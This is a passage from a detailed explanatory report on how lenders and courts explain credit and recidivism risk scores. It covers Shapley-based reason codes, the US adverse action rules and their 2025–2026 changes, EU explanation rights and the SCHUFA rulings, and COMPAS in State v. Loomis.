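| Average of all applicants | 45 | 33 | 48 | 126 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is 20 points for length of history when compared with applicants who barely passed, and 25 points for utilisation when compared with all applicants. The lender may use either comparison, or any other method that gives substantially similar results to one of them. This standard is loose because the two comparisons can put different reasons first.

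Both comparisons also require a separate score for each factor. In the toy model R = 4uh + 2d, delinquency has one, but utilisation and shortness of history contribute points jointly. A lender with such a model has to decide how to divide the joint points before it can rank its reasons.

### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed a four-step way to do this, and the bank later applied for a patent on it.

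The lender first groups related features into factors. In one simulated credit-card dataset, ten features become five factors: balances, age of the credit file, utilisation, delinquency and inquiries. Applicants can understand these factors more easily than three overlapping counts of late payments. Grouping also avoids some impossible records, because the calculation switches all the features in a factor together.

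The second step is to pick an approved baseline. Nair and colleagues discuss several, including the nearest point on the approval boundary. Their example uses a profile at the 75th percentile of each feature, with a default risk of 1.6 percent.

The lender then divides the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's by Shapley's rule, which averages each factor's effect over every order in which the factors can be switched. The scores are log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a default risk of p, because the model is simpler on that scale. With five factors, the calculation needs only 32 evaluations of the model. Finally, the lender names the factors with the largest contributions.

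These are the contributions for two declined applicants, where the bank refuses anyone with a risk above 25 percent:

| Factor | Applicant with a 29% risk | Applicant with an 86% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Age of credit file | 1.93 | 1.79 |
| Delinquency | 0 | 4.48 |
| Inquiries | 1.17 | 0 |
| Balances | 0.13 | −0.33 |
| Utilisation | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Total | 3.24 | 5.91 |

The first applicant's letter would list the age of the credit file and the number of inquiries as reasons, and the second's would list delinquency and the age of the file. Without grouping, the second applicant's four largest contributions would be three measures of late payment and the age of the file, so three of the four reasons would repeat the same problem.

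A lender can't get the same figures by calculating each feature's contribution and adding them up. For the second applicant, the separate contributions of the three delinquency features sum to 4.55, not 4.48, and those of the two balance features sum to −0.17, not −0.33. The differences are small here, but Sudjianto and Burakov warn that the two calculations don't agree in general. This affects lenders that run standard SHAP software on individual features and group the results afterwards.

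Nair and colleagues also argue that a credit model should be monotone where common sense requires it, so that more missed payments never lower the estimated risk. Otherwise, a denial letter could give a nonsensical reason. They imposed this constraint on six of the ten features, and the constrained network ranked applicants slightly more accurately on test data than the unconstrained one.

### Why the baseline should be near the passing score

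The applicant with a 29 percent risk narrowly failed. On the log-odds scale, this applicant is at −0.88, which is 0.22 above the threshold of −1.10 (a 25 percent risk). But the procedure divides up the whole distance between this applicant and a very safe customer, which is 3.24. About 93 percent of that distance separates someone who barely qualifies from someone who qualifies easily. The main reasons may be the same for the other 7 percent, the part that led to the denial, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

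Shanklin and colleagues give three arguments for a baseline close to the passing score. First, the letter is supposed to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, so the comparison should be with the standard for approval. Second, one of the two methods in the official interpretation already uses applicants at or slightly above that standard. Third, people who want to qualify next time need to know where they fell short of qualifying, which may not be where they differ most from an ideal customer. I find nothing in the procedure that prevents this choice, since it works with any approved baseline.

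Moving the baseline to the passing score doesn't settle the reasons, though, because many different people are near it. The second toy applicant, at (1, 0.5, 0.8), scores 3.6, just over the limit of 3. Two approved applicants at exactly 3 give opposite explanations:

| Baseline (u, h, d) | Utilisation | Shortness of history | Delinquency |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| (0.7, 0.5, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
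| (1, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The last two baselines are also counterfactuals, and each leaves out something that counted against the applicant, so a lender that used only one would risk omitting a principal reason. Averaging over many applicants near the passing score reduces that risk, but the lender still has to decide which applicants to include.

### Reasons from boosted trees

Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much that decision matters for boosted trees. They simulated credit records, declined the riskiest 20 percent, and compared each declined applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. They grouped the features into six blocks and switched whole blocks at a time. Credit limit, balance and utilisation formed one block, because utilisation is the balance divided by the limit.

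The 50 people were chosen in two ways. One was a random draw from everyone who had narrowly passed. The other took those whom the model's trees most often grouped with the applicant, meaning they were similar in the ways that affected the model's predictions. Switching from the random draw to the similar people changed the leading reason for 32 percent of declined applicants.

Other choices mattered much less than the comparison group. With that group held fixed, the trained model and the true formula behind the simulated data gave the same leading reason for 93 percent of applicants. Models from two other boosted-tree libraries agreed with the first model for at least 94 percent. A lender checking the reasons it gives applicants should therefore probably pay more attention to the comparison group than to the model.

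One applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 percent of a $30,809 credit limit. The random group also used 53 percent on average, but only about half of them had any delinquency. When the applicant was compared with this group, delinquency contributed 1.87 and revolving credit −0.07. Everyone in the similar group had a delinquency, and their average utilisation was 27 percent. When the applicant was compared with them, revolving credit contributed 1.14 and delinquency 0.61. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large.

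The same applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old. Yet against the random group, the age of the file was the second-largest reason, with a contribution of 0.40, because heavy borrowers in these simulated data are less risky when their files are young. A letter could lawfully give "length of credit history" as a reason without saying whether the history was too long or too short. The applicant would assume that 24 years was too short, when the model had penalised the file for being old.

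They also applied the method to 9,443 real home-equity credit records, with a cut-off that approved half the applicants. Delinquency was the leading reason for 39 percent of the declined applicants, revolving debt for 32 percent and the age of the credit file for 20 percent. The data contained no refusal letters to compare these reasons with. Even when the method identifies the correct leading block of variables, it doesn't settle how to word the reason, since "revolving credit" could mean high utilisation, a large balance or a low limit.

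Nair and colleagues object to any use of tree models in credit because two nearly identical applicants on either side of a split can get quite different scores. They think no lender could justify the difference to the person refused. They concede that the difference may be small when a model averages or adds up many trees. A smooth model also has to refuse one of two nearly identical applicants when their scores fall on either side of the approval threshold, so the objection seems stronger against single trees and coarse scorecards than against boosted trees.

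### When two factors count only together

Joint effects remain a problem even with a good baseline. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of an applicant with four weaknesses. A short credit history and high utilisation add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the rest of the file.

| Factor | Shapley contribution | Fall in log-odds from correcting this factor alone |
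|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 9.5 | 13.5 |

A letter with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries, but correcting either of the other two factors would help more. If the applicant were 3.5 above the threshold, correcting utilisation alone would be enough for approval, while correcting delinquency alone would not. If the utilisation figure were a reporting error, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

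There is still a case for dividing the joint effect among the factors. The Shapley contributions add up to 9.5, the gap between the applicant and the baseline. The figures in the last column add up to 13.5 because they count the same 4 points twice. If "principal reasons" means the factors that account for the largest shares of the gap, the Shapley ranking is the right one.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each alone can also fail badly. Suppose the 4 points apply when either a short history or high utilisation is present, and the applicant has both. Correcting only one doesn't lower the log-odds, so both factors get zero, even though together they account for the largest penalty in the file. Shapley's rule gives each factor 2 points.

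Regulation B requires lenders to state the principal reasons for a denial, but it doesn't define how to rank factors that act jointly or require lenders to quantify them. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender using the Shapley ranking needs to show that it serves the letter's purpose, which is to help applicants find errors and improve. They don't propose a replacement.

In practice, a lender could often avoid the problem. The official interpretation allows for up to four reasons, and a letter with four would name every factor in this example. A lender could also treat two strongly interacting factors as one group, which would get all 4 points and come first. In the network that Nair and colleagues trained, two pairs of features had noticeable interactions, and each pair was already within one group, one for utilisation and the other for debt. But a lender has to look for interactions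 to know whether its groups contain them, and grouping features by correlation won't always put interacting features together.

Other firms, including Upstart, Fiddler, H2O.ai and Zest AI, have proposed tools for writing these letters, but Shanklin and colleagues found less detail about how those tools work. They note that the research organisation FinRegLab, with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, tested such tools in a 2023 study of consumer lending, but judged the disclosed reasons by different criteria from their own. Tests of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, so a tool that does well on one criterion may not do well on another.

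### What changed in 2025 and 2026

CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that creditors' duty to give specific reasons applied in full, even if their algorithms prevented them from identifying those reasons accurately. The 2023 circular dealt with the proper use of the sample letters. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*.

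The withdrawal didn't change the duty. The statute, the section on notices and the official interpretation all remain, and none of them makes an exception for models that are hard to explain. A lender that can't identify its principal reasons still can't comply. Lenders and applicants have lost a plain statement from the regulator that the duty applies to algorithms, so an applicant's lawyer now has to argue the point from the older text.

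The bureau next amended the discrimination rules in Regulation B. It published the amendments on 22 April 2026, and they took effect on 21 July. They cover disparate impact, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office. They do not change the rules on adverse action notices, as the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that opposes the amendments, confirms in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

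The amendments removed the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. A lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need and that no less harmful means could meet that need as well. Regulation B now states that the act doesn't provide for this test. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, adds that lenders still may not use a neutral feature as a proxy for a protected characteristic if they intend to advantage or disadvantage people based on that characteristic.

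The new rule changes what an explanation can prove. Suppose a lender's letters often cite short credit histories, and the people it refuses for that reason are disproportionately recent immigrants. Under the effects test, a challenger could combine the letters with statistics on refusals and ask whether another model would do as well with less disparity. Such a model could exist because of predictive multiplicity, which means that an equally accurate model may refuse different people. Under the new rule, the challenger has to show that the lender meant to disadvantage people by national origin. An attribution showing that the model relied on credit history doesn't show why the lender included it.

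According to Shanklin and colleagues, the letters were always aimed mainly at intentional discrimination, which remains illegal. But a lender that discriminates on purpose has the strongest motive to choose a baseline that keeps the real reason out of the letter.

Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* calls it unclear whether the courts will accept the bureau's reading of the act. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in the federal court in Washington to have the amendments vacated, arguing that they conflict with the statute and that the bureau didn't respond adequately to comments. According to NCLC, the alliance didn't ask the court to suspend the amendments in the meantime.

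Other laws also still allow claims based on unequal effects. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other loans tied to housing, and some states, including California, Massachusetts and New York, have strong credit discrimination laws. Someone refused a car loan or a credit card can't rely on the Fair Housing Act, so unless a court rejects the bureau's reading, whether they can bring such a claim depends on the state where they live.

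## The European right to an explanation of a credit score

An American lender must state its principal reasons for refusing credit. In the European Union, an applicant can also ask how their score was produced, and sometimes can ask a credit bureau they have never dealt with. Three EU laws give this right in different words, and none prescribes a method for producing the explanation. Courts have therefore had to decide what applicants can demand, mostly in cases about credit scores.

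### Which law applies to which decision

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The article refers to decisions covered by Article 22, which are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

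Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, applicable since 20 November 2026, has a much lower threshold than the GDPR. As Górski points out, the assessment of creditworthiness only has to *involve* automated processing of personal data. Many banks have told European supervisors that their models merely support a human decision. Such a bank might argue that the GDPR right doesn't arise because its decisions aren't solely automated, but this argument fails under the directive. The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to adopt by 20 November 2025. Germany missed that deadline, and a Bundestag committee was still reporting on the bill in April 2026 (*Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz*, 2026).

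Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that an organisation makes using the output of a high-risk AI system, such as one that scores individuals' credit.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Any automated processing of personal data in a creditworthiness assessment | A decision using a high-risk system's output, with significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
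| Who must explain | Whoever controls the processing, which can be a credit bureau | The lender | The organisation using the system |
| What they must explain | The logic, significance and envisaged consequences | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't yet apply to lenders. The EU has postponed them for credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the leasing industry association Leaseurope. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the act, under Article 86, so the postponement doesn't automatically delay it. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and a lender could argue that it has no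 effect until the rules classifying credit models as high-risk apply. The Leaseurope notice doesn't address this point.

The date hardly matters for most consumer loans, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right to an explanation. Górski concludes that Article 86 doesn't apply to credit scoring at all, which probably goes too far. A self-employed builder who borrows for the business isn't a consumer, so the directive doesn't apply. If a loan officer really makes the decision, the GDPR right may not apply either, and Article 86 could then be the builder's only source of a right to an explanation.

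### When calculating a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates the probability that a person will meet their payment obligations and sends it to lenders. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), one lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it withheld the elements of the calculation and their weights as a trade secret. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

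If SCHUFA had been right that only the lender made a decision, nobody could have given the loan applicant the explanation. The lender generally wouldn't know how the score was calculated, and SCHUFA, which did know, would have had no decision to explain.

The Court of Justice closed this gap in case C-634/21. Article 22 applies when a decision rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects the person. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The effect was significant because banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low, as the German court that referred the case had found. So when a lender "draws strongly" on a bureau's score, the bureau's calculation is itself an automated decision.

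The bureau therefore needs a legal basis for the score as well as an explanation of it. Article 22 prohibits such automated decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The German court doubted that Germany's law on scoring qualified, because it regulated how scores are used but not how they are calculated.

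The position is less clear when a bank feeds the bureau's score into its own model as one feature among many. If the toy lender bought its score from a bureau and denied everyone above 3, the bureau would effectively have made the decision. A bank that combined the same score with income, savings and employment might not be drawing strongly on it, even though the score could change the outcome in some cases.

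Explanations were slow to follow. Hesse's data protection authority had rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the authority had to take action against SCHUFA to make it meet its duty to inform people about their scores.

### The €10 phone contract

An Austrian case, C-203/22, was about what the explanation must contain, rather than who must give it, as in OQ's case. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had breached the GDPR by failing to provide meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least to explain adequately why it couldn't. A second court, which had to enforce that decision, didn't know what the company had to do in practice, so it asked the Court of Justice.

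According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell the customer how far a change in the data would have led to a different result. Merely giving the customer an algorithm isn't enough, because that isn't a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

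The suggestion about varying the data closely matches a counterfactual explanation. In the toy model R = 4uh + 2d, the lender could tell the applicant at (1, 1, 1) that it would have approved the loan if utilisation had been 0.25. But a variation doesn't have to be the nearest one that reverses the decision. The lender could also report that, without any missed payments, the score would have been 4, still too high. A counterfactual search would discard this result, but an applicant thinking of disputing the missed payments would want to know it.

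A credit bureau has a further difficulty because it produces the score but each lender sets its own threshold. If a bureau had supplied the toy score, it could say that a utilisation of 0.25 would have lowered the score from 6 to 3. It couldn't say whether a score of 3 would have met the lender's threshold unless the lender had disclosed it.

Nor would a counterfactual on its own meet the Court's main requirement, because it doesn't reveal which other data the lender used. A better explanation from the toy lender would be something like this:

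- The lender used three facts: the share of available credit in use, the length of the credit history and recent missed payments.
- Missed payments add up to 2 points, whatever else is in the file.
- Heavy borrowing and a short history add up to 4 points, but only in combination.
- This applicant got the maximum of 6 points. Using a quarter of the available credit would have brought the total down to 3, the highest score that the lender approves.

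Applicants can follow that without seeing the formula. But any such list for a model with a few hundred boosted trees would leave things out, and the lender would choose what to omit.

Handing over the algorithm has the opposite fault, since a neural network's weights describe it completely but are useless to a customer. The algorithm is still useful to a regulator, because an expert could run the network on altered records.

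The Court of Justice applied much the same division to trade secrets. A company that considers some of the information secret must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. National law can't automatically exclude the right whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret. If the disputed material includes the model, the authority could also test it directly, as Bordt and colleagues recommend for outside examiners.

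### The German SCHUFA judgments of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four cases, I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25, in which people had asked SCHUFA to explain their scores. The reasoning is almost identical in all four, according to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), which quotes from the written judgments.

*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the first case. In October 2023, SCHUFA sent a man a letter with a table of all the scores it had passed to its customers over the previous twelve months. For each score, SCHUFA graded several types of data on a scale that started at "++". The probabilities that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 percent, even among scores requested by the same bank, and the letter didn't explain why.

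Rijo lists the data types:

- general data, such as date of birth, gender and number of addresses
- past payment defaults
- credit activity in the previous year, such as applications for credit cards
- use of credit, such as the amount borrowed
- length of credit history
- in some circumstances, address data

The man sued for an explanation of how SCHUFA had calculated the scores. A court in Chemnitz dismissed this part of his claim, but the Higher Regional Court in Dresden partly upheld it. The Dresden court ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weighting of the criteria that influenced the score "most strongly" and to explain the score's informative value. SCHUFA didn't have to disclose the algorithm.

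The Federal Court set aside the orders against SCHUFA, but said the 2023 letter wasn't enough if the score amounted to an automated decision. In that case, SCHUFA would have to explain the criteria behind its grade for each data type and how it weighted the types against one another. It would also have to address obvious discrepancies, such as the widely differing scores for one bank. It wouldn't have to provide a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation.

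Explaining the weighting is easy for a scorecard that adds up fixed points. When features interact, as in the toy model, a bureau could report either a feature's average weight across everyone or its weight in one person's case. According to Górski, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required only aggregate weights, but in the SCHUFA case the Court of Justice's Advocate General wanted both aggregate weights and the reasons for the individual result.

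A factor's overall weight in a model can mislead someone asking about their own score. In Górski's example, income has half the weight overall, but credit history might decide the outcome for one applicant. The German judgment seems to require at least some individual explanation, since it covers the grades in one man's letter and the discrepancies between his scores.

SCHUFA argued in general terms that such explanations would reveal a trade secret. The Federal Court rejected this argument, following the Austrian case. Even a genuine trade secret is not absolutely protected, and a court or supervisory authority has to weigh the competing interests. SCHUFA can still try to keep particular details confidential, but it can't refuse the whole explanation just by calling its method secret.

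The Federal Court held that a score affects someone significantly only if a third party relies on it decisively when making, performing or ending a contract. The Dresden court had thought it irrelevant whether the scores had actually affected the claimants, so the Federal Court sent that question back for it to examine for each score. The claimants must also reword two of their requests, because the Federal Court found "most strongly" and "informative value" too vague.

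The court eased the burden of proof because claimants would struggle to show what happened inside a bank. Pfitzer explains that a claimant has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company, or one affiliated with it, made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive, and SCHUFA has to cast doubt on that presumption. Six higher regional courts had required more of claimants. The argument that German banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves did not persuade the court, because that duty doesn't show how much weight they give the score in practice.

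The presumption doesn't help with the base score, a general figure that was 20.22 percent in this man's case. SCHUFA says it calculates this score, unlike its other scores, only to inform the person concerned and never sends it to anyone else. If the Dresden court finds this is true, SCHUFA won't have to explain how it calculated the score.

The Federal Court also found that the GDPR gives no right to an explanation of a score's informative value, because the right of access does not cover evidence that a model is scientifically sound. People can therefore find out how SCHUFA calculated their score but not how often such scores turn out to be wrong. Germany's law on scoring requires a scientifically recognised statistical method, so a regulator can investigate the model's reliability, but a person with a bad score has to rely on the regulator to do so.

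Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts"), warns that the judgments set a dangerous course. The title is a fair description of the third condition. Someone who wants to check a score before applying for a mortgage can't demand an explanation under this provision, because they haven't been refused yet.

Hubrig adds that the judgments drew little attention, partly because SCHUFA was already replacing its scoring model. Blasek (2025) counts more than 250 criteria in the old model, across six scores for different industries, with over 100 described as partly difficult to explain. A simpler model would make the duty to explain easier to meet, but it wouldn't change the limits on who can ask for an explanation.

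### Whether a technical explanation is enough

The Court of Justice suggested explaining a credit score by varying the data, but lenders mostly use attribution methods such as SHAP. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to identify which methods best suit the AI Act. They left out integrated gradients because they considered only methods that work with any type of model.

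They first translated the law into technical properties. In their reading, an explanation under Article 86 must name the features that mattered and no others, stay stable when the input changes slightly, and be short. It should also be hard to manipulate, but they gave this property only half weight. They then rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on each property, divided the ratings by 5 and averaged them within three categories: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. The overall score is the mean of the three category averages.

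For example, DiCE, the method Mothilal and colleagues developed for finding varied counterfactuals, gets 1 for stability and 4 for resistance to manipulation. Its robustness is therefore (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 1.5 = 0.4. Applying the same calculation to four of the methods gives these results:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity (higher means shorter) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
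| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors (short if-then rules) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Sovrano and colleagues stress that a high score isn't proof of compliance. They checked that the ranking held when the legal weights changed by up to 0.2, but they didn't vary the ratings, which seem less reliable than the weights. ChatGPT produced the first ratings, and the three researchers then revised every one.

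Some of the final ratings are hard to accept. SHAP gets full marks for naming only features that matter, but Sundararajan and Najmi showed that one common version gives nonzero attributions to features the model never uses. DiCE gets the lowest mark for stability because its counterfactuals change from run to run. An exact search can avoid that, although its answers may still change sharply when the applicant's data change slightly. If a counterfactual method matched SHAP's 4 for stability and kept DiCE's other ratings, it would also score 0.80 overall. The ranking is therefore weak evidence against the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested.

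*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), an earlier review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya, Huber and colleagues, looked beyond the AI Act to data protection, company law and product liability. It concluded that each area of law requires explanations to have different properties and that existing methods don't fully provide them, especially correctness.

Górski thinks that better methods wouldn't solve the problem. In earlier studies that Górski draws on, people didn't know how to interpret the output of tools such as LIME and SHAP, and tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike the arguments they were used to. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge isn't expected to describe the brain activity behind a ruling, but can't justify it simply by reporting that an expert witness decided the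 case. Górski would hold a bank that relies on a credit bureau to the same standard.

The bank should instead set out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument connecting them to the refusal. The Consumer Credit Directive, for instance, limits the assessment to financial information that is relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate to the loan. The bank would have to show that counting a short credit history against someone meets that standard. An attribution cannot show this, because it measures only how much the history affected the score.

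The weakness of Górski's proposal is that a justification needn't reflect how the lender reached the score. A higher court can overturn a judgment on appeal if the judge's reasons are bad, but a declined applicant has no comparable way to test a bank's letter. The risk grows if a language model drafts the letter from the case file and the output of explanation tools. Górski considers this possible in principle but warns that such models can present false information as fact.

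Górski's paper argues for a right to both a technical explanation and a legal justification, although its title is against explainable AI. The Austrian ruling also supports a right to the technical explanation, because it requires a company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. For the toy lender, a paragraph on the importance of paying bills on time would be a reasonable justification for counting missed payments, but a misleading explanation of the refusal at (1, 1, 1), which didn't depend on missed payments.

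## Risk scores in sentencing, and the case for models that can be read

A judge has to give reasons for a sentence with or without a risk score, which is only one piece of the evidence, whereas a bank's only reason for refusing a loan may be the applicant's score. Courts have therefore had to decide how much a defendant is entitled to know about the risk score.

The meaning of a recidivism score depends on what its developer counts as reoffending. Many American tools count any new arrest. RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, counts only people who return to prison under a new sentence within five years of release. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, prefer this stricter definition, because an arrest isn't a conviction and arrest rates often differ between demographic groups.

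In the United States, probation and parole officers were the first to use risk scores, to decide how closely to supervise people. Judges now also see the scores when setting bail and sentencing. In Catalonia, risk scores inform decisions about parole and prison conditions.

COMPAS is one of the most widely used American tools. Its core version turns the answers to 137 questions into two scores from 1 to 10, one for any reoffending and one for violence, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*. Scores of 8 or more count as high. The questions include whether the defendant's parents ever went to prison and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. Equivant, formerly Northpointe, sells COMPAS and keeps the weights secret.

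The Public Safety Assessment, which judges use before trial, is a point system with nine factors, such as age, pending charges and past convictions. Its developers have published the points for each factor, so a defence lawyer can recalculate the score by hand. *Man and machine* (2026) notes that both this tool and COMPAS resemble an older questionnaire, the LSI-R, and that advanced machine learning seems to be rare in criminal risk assessment. COMPAS's own documentation describes a weighted sum of a few subscales and two age variables. People could probably read this formula if the company published it, as Rudin points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018).

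### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores, which were high on all three risk scales. It also included a warning that the scores weren't meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison.

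The prosecutor cited the scores anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that the court violated his right to due process by using COMPAS, for three reasons. He couldn't check whether the scores were accurate, because the weights were secret. The scores described groups, while he had a right to an individual sentence. And COMPAS took his sex into account.

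The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It said Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his record, such as the entry for 12 previous arrests, and could argue that other information showed the scores to be wrong. The court said group data would be a problem if the score decided the sentence, but the score was one factor among several. It also found that using sex made the tool more accurate, and that Loomis hadn't shown that the judge relied on his sex in sentencing him.

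The court did restrict how judges may use COMPAS. They can't use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it can't be the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must state these limits and warn the judge that:

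- the company has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies have asked whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk
- nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring
- its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing

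These rules are hard to enforce. The trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this as evidence that the score hadn't been decisive. Most judges could say the same, since a defendant with a high score usually has a bad record that also supports the sentence. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. A defendant has little chance of proving that a judge relied on the score rather than only considering it.

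The justices didn't understand the tool well themselves. Justice Abrahamson recorded that they had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The court had refused a brief from Northpointe, even though, as Abrahamson wrote, it "needed all the help it could get."

### What an explanation could have added

Loomis claimed that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor. The state replied that COMPAS scored men and women the same way and then ranked each person against others of the same sex. Northpointe could have tested these claims without disclosing the weights by running Loomis's answers again with only his sex changed. A different raw score would have supported Loomis, while the same raw score with a different rank from 1 to 10 would have supported the state.

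Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner, needed the same kind of test after the parole board turned him down and he noticed a mistake on his COMPAS form. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) report in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that he couldn't get the decision changed because he couldn't show that the mistake had affected his score. Being able to check his answers, which was enough for the court in Loomis's case, didn't help him. Running the model once with the corrected answer would have shown whether the mistake changed his score.

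Explanations are much less useful when the data are correct. Rudin gives an example of a point system, produced by an algorithm, that estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release:

| Fact about the person | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two prior arrests | 1 |
| At least five prior arrests | 1 more |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

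A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9 percent, 1 means 50 percent, 2 means 73.1 percent and 3 means 88.1 percent. A man who would be 23 at release and has five prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, has 3 points. If the court calls any risk above 50 percent high, he needs to lose 2 points to avoid that label.

Two counterfactuals each change only one fact about the defendant. He could have had fewer than two arrests, or he could be 40 at release. He can't undo the arrests, and to be 40 at release he would have to spend another 17 years in prison. A longer sentence would therefore lower his risk score, but that doesn't justify imposing one.

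An attribution can compare the defendant with a 30-year-old who has never been arrested and has 0 points. Of the defendant's 3 points, 2 come from his arrests and 1 from his age. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give this split if each line of the table is a feature that is either on or off, because the score is the sum of the points. The defendant could have read the same figures off the table.

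The attribution doesn't show that either fact is a proper ground for punishment. Youth raises the score, but judges often treat it as a reason for leniency because young people are less blameworthy. Arrests reflect policing as well as conduct, and *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) points out that, because of racial profiling, a person can't necessarily avoid them by behaving differently. More generally, the Wisconsin Supreme Court called risk scores a "poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence, because sentences are also meant to punish past wrongdoing and deter others, and a prediction of reoffending has little to do with either.

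### Explaining a secret model from outside

Researchers who wanted to know whether COMPAS used race had only its scores for real defendants and some of the facts behind those scores. They couldn't run COMPAS on altered records, so they built models that imitated it and examined those.

This can go wrong even when the imitation is perfect. Suppose a secret score depends only on age, and is 8 at age 20, 4 at age 30 and 2 at age 40. In the available data, all the black defendants are 20 or 40 and all the white defendants are 30. An outsider assumes that age counts in a straight line and fits this formula:

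score = 14 − 0.3 × age, minus 1 if the defendant is white

The formula gives 8, 4 and 2, matching every score in the data. It also appears to show that white defendants get a point off for their race, but the secret model doesn't use race. The race term compensates for the bend in the age curve.

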